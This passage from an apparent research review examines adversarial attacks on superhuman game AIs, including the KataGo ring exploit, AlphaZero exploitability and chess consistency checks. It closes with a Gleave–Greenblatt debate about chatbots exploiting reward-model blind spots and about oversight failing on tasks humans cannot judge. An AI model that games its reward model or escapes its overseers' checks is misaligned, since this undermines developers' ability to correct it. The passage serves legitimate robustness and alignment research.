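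The KataGo results give this last idea mixed support at best. As it predicts, extra search helped the unrepaired networks only slowly, and they had hardly seen any large rings. But the benefit of search did not grow steadily with ring training. Going from 4,096 to 65,536 visits cut the attacker's odds of winning by a factor of about five against the December 2023 network, but only by a factor of two to two and a half against the May 2024 network and the nine-round defender. Those networks faced different adversaries, which may explain the difference.

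### What would count as scale solving the problem

Branwen suspects that exploits may never disappear but may become harder to find as systems grow. Scale could then solve the practical problem without producing a flawless program, as long as the resources needed to attack grew faster than those needed to defend.

Howe and colleagues measured this balance for language models by comparing the compute a defender used for adversarial training, D, with the compute an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time, A. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the relationship was close to a straight line, so A grows roughly as D^s, where *s* is the slope. In every case they studied, *s* was below 1, which means that doubling the defender's compute less than doubles the compute the attacker needs. If *s* were 0.5, for example, the defender would have to use four times as much compute to double the attacker's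 requirement.

Larger models shifted the whole trade-off between attack and defence in the defender's favour. If that trend continued, a large enough model with enough adversarial training would eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. Howe and colleagues present this as an extrapolation, and none of their models had reached that point.

Nobody has measured such a line for Go, and the available figures show that one could easily mislead, because the compute needed to improve one attack is a poor guide to the compute needed to find another. Wang and colleagues estimated by eye that their retrained adversary would need about 10,000 GPU-days to win 90% of its games against the May 2023 network. The original adversary had reached 94% against the unrepaired program with about 1,200. The defender's ring positions had taken almost no compute, so defence seemed to have gained a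 large advantage. The large-ring attack then succeeded against the better-defended May 2024 network after only 293 further GPU-days.

The two settings also differ in whether an attack can be reused. Howe and colleagues had to run their main attack again for every input. A ring adversary takes a great deal of computation to train, but it can then win any number of games, and a strong amateur can learn the method from its game records and use it without a computer.

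Wang and colleagues tracked the adversary's compute partly to rule out the trivial success of training a stronger Go program than the victim. This suggests that scale will have solved the problem in Go when playing better Go takes less compute than any other way of beating the program. The defended KataGo networks fall far short of this standard, since the attacks on them took between 5% and 26% of the victim's training compute and produced adversaries that are poor at Go.

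A fair test would train networks of several sizes on the same games, with the same share of ring positions, and give several independent attackers the same amount of computation to use against each network. If exploiting rings came to require an impractical amount of computation and the attackers found no other weakness, the results would considerably strengthen the narrow-flaw view. If the attackers switched to exploits in ordinary fights that took little computation, the results would support the pattern-matching view, however well the larger networks handled rings.

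## What the exploits suggest about other highly capable systems

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo partly because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They reasoned that if even KataGo could lose to a very weak player, many other AI systems are probably vulnerable too. This inference depends on whether KataGo was a hard target, and on how other strong programs do when researchers look for their mistakes.

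### Whether Go was a hard target

Wang and colleagues had two main reasons to expect KataGo to be hard to exploit. First, Go is a contest, so a program that does well in ordinary games should also cope with an opponent who is trying to make it fail. Second, KataGo was far stronger than any human, whereas in 2023 the best language models were still worse than people at many tasks. KataGo also uses search to simulate the consequences of a move before playing it, which ought to catch some blunders.

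The attack was difficult to carry out. Gleave recalls that after patching KataGo against premature passing, the team doubted their method could beat it and considered cancelling the training run. They let it continue because they had idle processors, and a few days later the adversary's win rate jumped. Branwen points out that attacks on image classifiers, by contrast, often take seconds.

However, the argument assumes that skill and self-play protect a program, and the attack's success is evidence that they protect it less than people thought. If so, KataGo was an easier target than its strength suggested, and its defeat implies less about weaker systems.

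Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and they call for tests in other games. Several things favour an attacker in Go. The adversary could play a million games, each with a clear result, against an exact copy of its victim, which never changed in response. Losing one group usually decides the game, so a program can play two hundred good moves and still lose because of one weakness.

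Some of these conditions also hold for commercial systems. Branwen suggests that someone could hide a long search for exploits among the many ordinary queries a language model receives. He expects frequently retrained systems to be safer from such a search than fixed ones, because each new version would probably be immune to most of the old exploits.

Another objection is that nothing outside Go resembles a ring of stones. One participant in the online discussion of the attack called it "a curiosity at best", because it exploits large loops on a game board, and expected new training to remove it. Another replied that a lack of further exploits would prove little, since hardly anyone has a reason to look for them. This participant doubted that the first would offer thousand-to-one odds against someone finding a new weakness in fifty researcher-years of searching. Tseng and colleagues have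 since found the gift attack, though it rarely works when KataGo searches deeply.

The ring shape surely has no counterpart in driving or conversation. But if the error arose because a shortcut gave the right answer in nearly every training game, similar errors could arise in any domain. Other games are a good place to check, because researchers can measure how strong the programs are and can often tell when a program has made a mistake.

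### An attack on a copy of AlphaZero

The closest parallel to the KataGo attack comes from Timbers and colleagues, who developed a general method for estimating how badly a program can lose. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the exploitability of a strategy π is

e(π) = max u(σ, π) − v

where u(σ, π) is the average result of strategy σ against π, the maximum is over every possible σ, and v is the result when both sides play perfectly. Nobody can compute this for Go, because it would require finding the best possible opponent. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers and colleagues instead trained an opponent with deep reinforcement learning and search. Whatever that opponent achieves is a lower bound on e(π).

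Their Go victim was a private copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and each side plays Black half the time, v is 0. Their 90% win rate against the program without search then gives an exploitability of at least 0.8, and their 65% at 800 visits gives at least 0.3. For comparison, the cyclic adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits gives at least about 0.95. Wang and colleagues estimate that the AlphaZero copy at 800 visits was at least as strong as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman.

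Gleave took the two projects as strong evidence that the AlphaZero approach is inherently vulnerable, because two teams had found distinct exploits in different programs. He believed the exploits were distinct because an early version of the other paper showed a final board that didn't look like the result of capturing a large ring. It showed no move history, so he could not be sure. Branwen noticed that the early version described the exploit as an odd error in how AlphaZero evaluated passing at the end of the game. That sounds much like the pass attack on KataGo, which a simple rule stopped.

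If the exploit involved passing, it withstood more search than the passing exploit against KataGo, which failed at 32 visits. Branwen says Timbers and colleagues might also have found the ring attack if they had first blocked the easier exploit. The published results therefore support the claim that another strong Go program had a serious weakness, but do not show whether it had one or several. They also come from the same game and much the same training method, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of systems.

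### Adding harmless stones

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues looked for errors in single positions instead of trying to win whole games. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones in places where a stone makes no difference, mostly inside territory that one side already controls. They then checked whether a program that was right about the original position was wrong about the altered one.

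To automate the search, they used KataGo with 800 visits as an examiner. Let *s* be the original position and *s′* the altered one, V the examiner's estimate of the chance of winning, and *v* the estimate of the program under test. An attack on the program's evaluation succeeded if

- |V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1, so the added stones hardly mattered
- |v(s) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15, so the program was roughly right at first
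- |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ 0.5, so it was badly wrong afterwards.

An attack on the program's choice of move succeeded if, by the examiner's estimate, the new move lowered the chance of winning by at least 0.5. The examiner could make the same mistake as the program under test, so the researchers had the examiner evaluate the best move from the original position.

Lan and colleagues tested KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI on 99 games. When the programs played without search, adding at most two stones produced a badly wrong evaluation in 98% to 100% of the games and a losing move in 92% to 97%. Against KataGo with 50 visits, on 19 of the games, the rates were 58% and 68%, respectively. These figures are high partly because each game offered an average of about 600,000 altered positions, and one success among them was enough for the game to count.

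Three amateur players checked a sample of 100 cases and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They could always see that the program's new move was a mistake when it had played without search, but only 70% of the time when it had searched, because the search had removed the most obvious blunders and left subtler ones.

Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the board, so an added pointless stone of KataGo's own colour appears in the input as a move KataGo has just chosen. An attacker who could force KataGo to make a particular move could also win much more easily, for example by making it resign. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to steer a real game into the positions they found. The tests with search also used fewer visits than the 128 or so at which Wang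 and colleagues think KataGo overtakes the best humans.

The errors occurred in games between programs, professionals and amateurs, so they did not depend on one rare shape. This seems to favour the pattern-matching view, although Lan and colleagues traced many of the bad moves to a single flaw, the networks' over-reliance on the last move. When they averaged KataGo's policy output for the real move order with its output for a different order, the success rate of attacks on its choice of move fell from 84% to 58% for one added stone and from 100% to 89% for two. Over-reliance on the last move explains some of the failures, but most games still contained one after the correction.

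In a smaller test, the researchers found that a strong program for NoGo, a game that uses Go stones but forbids captures, could also make mistakes that a much weaker program would avoid. They attacked a neural network that played without search and had won all 1,000 of its games against a traditional search program. In 10 of 20 games, they found an altered position in which the network made a serious mistake that the weaker program could recognise.

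### Contradictions in chess programs

A chess program's evaluation of a single position is hard to check if nobody plays as well as the program. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) avoided this difficulty by comparing evaluations that logically have to agree. For example, if a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change who should win. If the program's evaluation changes sharply after the move, at least one evaluation must be wrong, even if nobody can say which.

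Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero with a search of 400 positions per evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play. Its evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a difference of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win.

| Change that should not affect the evaluation | Positions tested | Difference above 0.1 | Difference above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
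| Playing the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were extreme. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed White to force checkmate. After the move, its estimate fell to zero.

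Fluri and colleagues found that eight times as much search cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. If that trend continued, cutting failures to a tenth would take 13 to 80 times as much search. They also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the most promising positions, to look for rotated boards that Leela evaluated inconsistently. In its first run, evaluations differed by more than 0.75 for 0.09% of the boards, compared with 0.01% of randomly chosen ones. Random testing can therefore make a program look more reliable than it would be against someone searching for its mistakes.

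Leela failed all four checks, and the positions had no obvious theme, so the failures look more like many scattered errors than a single cluster. They probably don't all have the same cause. Pawns move in only one direction, so ordinary chess games do little to teach a network that turning a pawnless board sideways doesn't change the evaluation. This gap in training resembles the scarcity of rings in Go training. The rook move looks more like an ordinary oversight in which the search missed a tactic.

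Such contradictions also occur in programs without neural networks. Fluri and colleagues also tested Stockfish, another superhuman chess program, both with a neural network and with an older evaluation function that human experts wrote by hand. Both versions failed every kind of check. The older version was built from human chess concepts and still contradicted itself, so inconsistency alone is poor evidence that a program has no concepts. A limited search can produce contradictions even when no concept is missing, so only failures that show a missing concept would support the pattern-matching view.

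The same study also tested, on a small scale, whether fixing one kind of error fixes others. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, often gave probabilities for an event and its opposite that did not add up to 100%. When Fluri and colleagues instructed it to consider both questions together, serious errors of this kind fell from 10.9% of 175 pairs to 2.9%. But its answers to reworded questions and its conditional probabilities both became slightly less consistent. Each of these two changes amounts to about five questions, and the researchers changed only the instructions and did not retrain the model, so this is only weak evidence that each kind of consistency has to be improved separately.

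### Looking for many failures at once

Branwen argues that a good search for weaknesses should return a whole list of them, which the Go adversaries were not rewarded for producing. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MADRID, a method built to produce such a list, and applies it to TiZero, one of the strongest programs for a simulated football game.

MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and groups game situations by which cell the ball is in. It changes a situation slightly and estimates how much better a reference program would do there than TiZero. For each cell and reference program, it stores the situation where TiZero does worst by this measure, then makes further changes to the stored situations. One weakness it found involves the offside rule.

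A search like MADRID suits the dispute over Go better than an ordinary adversary does, but its results need careful interpretation. MADRID spreads its findings across the pitch by design, so failures in many places may still have a single cause. TiZero is also strong only compared with other football programs, a much lower standard than KataGo meets. A similar search in Go would have to sort failures by type of fight instead of location, and give the Go program a minimum number of visits so that the results did not fill up with errors that a little tree search removes.

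### How far the results carry

None of these tests produced anything quite like the ring attack, which a person can learn, set up through legal moves and use to beat even programs that search deeply. Lan et al. and Fluri et al. found errors in far more varied positions, but nobody has shown that an opponent could use them to win regularly. Scattered errors seem to be common in very strong programs, while dependable ways to exploit them may be much rarer. This is easier to reconcile with the narrow-flaw view than with the strong version of the pattern-matching view, although few researchers have looked for such exploits outside Go.

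The training method may matter as much as the game. Wang and colleagues suggest that some alternatives to simple self-play could be more robust. Counterfactual regret minimisation, for example, repeatedly shifts a strategy towards the choices that would have done better in earlier play, and a program based on it has beaten professional poker players. It is difficult to use in very large games, but other methods have worked in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree about 10^175 times larger than Go's. Developers can also train a program against a varied population of opponents, though this takes more computation. If programs trained in these ways proved much harder to exploit, the Go results would reflect a weakness of self-play more than a general fact about capable systems.

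After the attempts to defend KataGo failed, two researchers from outside the attack team commented on the work in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024). Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, called it "some of the strongest evidence to date" that it is hard to make advanced models behave robustly as intended. Huan Zhang, who worked on the experiments with added stones, said it left open how to build real-world agents that people can trust. He thinks the main lesson is that "we do not fully understand the AI systems we build today", rather than that people will keep important cognitive advantages for some time, as the results might seem to suggest.

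Casper claims that such flaws are hard to repair, and the failed defences directly support this, at least for Go. Zhang's claim fits both accounts of the flaw, because researchers failed to predict the ring error whether it was an isolated defect or one of many.

### When one AI system judges another

The Go results may matter most where developers use one AI system to train another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people compare a chatbot's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model, much as researchers trained the Go adversary to beat a fixed network. If the reward model has a blind spot, the chatbot may learn to exploit it instead of giving better answers.

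Gleave and his co-workers presented this as a serious problem for plans to keep AI systems aligned with what their users want, since many of those plans depend on a helper system to guide or check the main one. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, disagreed in the discussion that followed. He accepted that AI systems are not robust, but thought the main consequence was that training would need more human feedback. When a chatbot learns to exploit errors in the reward model, people rate the new answers, the reward model learns from the ratings, and training continues. He called this method "already very fault tolerant" and thought a similar argument applied to more elaborate schemes, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a judge.

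Greenblatt also saw little reason for safety researchers to prioritise this problem, because companies already have a commercial interest in getting more out of each piece of human feedback and can make progress by trial and error. He did not expect that occasionally learning to exploit a reward model during training would make a model generalise much worse.

Gleave conceded much of this for the standard method. He thought that, at worst, the chatbot would keep moving from one exploit to the next, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. He also thought the method would probably work with enough human feedback and careful tuning. He said the exchange had moved him towards Greenblatt's framing of the problem.

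Gleave still thought that the amount of feedback needed could be a serious obstacle, because it might grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task. If a ring fight in Go had eight features with three possibilities each, a reward model that learned each feature separately would need about 24 lessons, while one that learned each combination separately would need 6,561. With sixteen features, the numbers would be 48 and about 43 million. He added that the method may work much less well for some tasks than for others, and that companies under economic pressure would probably build systems for the difficult tasks anyway, using less reliable measures of success.

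Greenblatt and Gleave differed most over tasks too complex for people to judge. Greenblatt's process of correction requires somebody to notice that the reward model is wrong, and Gleave argued that it fails when nobody can. He thought Greenblatt's best answer was a helper that declines to judge inputs designed to fool it, so that another procedure can handle them. Detecting such inputs is an unsolved problem, but Gleave thought it might be much easier than making the helper judge them all correctly.

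The narrow-flaw view of KataGo fits Greenblatt's position better. If a helper's understanding is mostly sound, each correction should fix a whole class of errors, and exploits should become rarer as feedback accumulates. On the pattern-matching view, each correction would cover little more than the cases people had rated, and the chatbot would keep finding new kinds of failure, which is close to what Gleave fears. Even a narrow flaw needs correcting, though, because a chatbot that trains against its reward model for long enough needs to find only one flaw to exploit it.

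KataGo's record gives each of them some support. Feedback worked quickly against known attacks, but new attackers still beat the repaired networks. In the nine-round experiment, attacking took far more computation than defending, which seems to favour Greenblatt's view. With a reward model, however, the developers supply the computation for the attack themselves, because training the chatbot also searches for exploits. They can make exploits harder to reach by penalising the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour, a restriction that the Go adversary never faced.

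Evidence from Go cannot settle the disagreement over tasks that people are unable to judge. Whenever an adversary captured a ring of KataGo's stones, the rules showed that KataGo had been wrong, and its developers could add the position to its training. A reward model that has been fooled gives a high score, and without a reliable independent judgement its developers would not know there was an error to correct.
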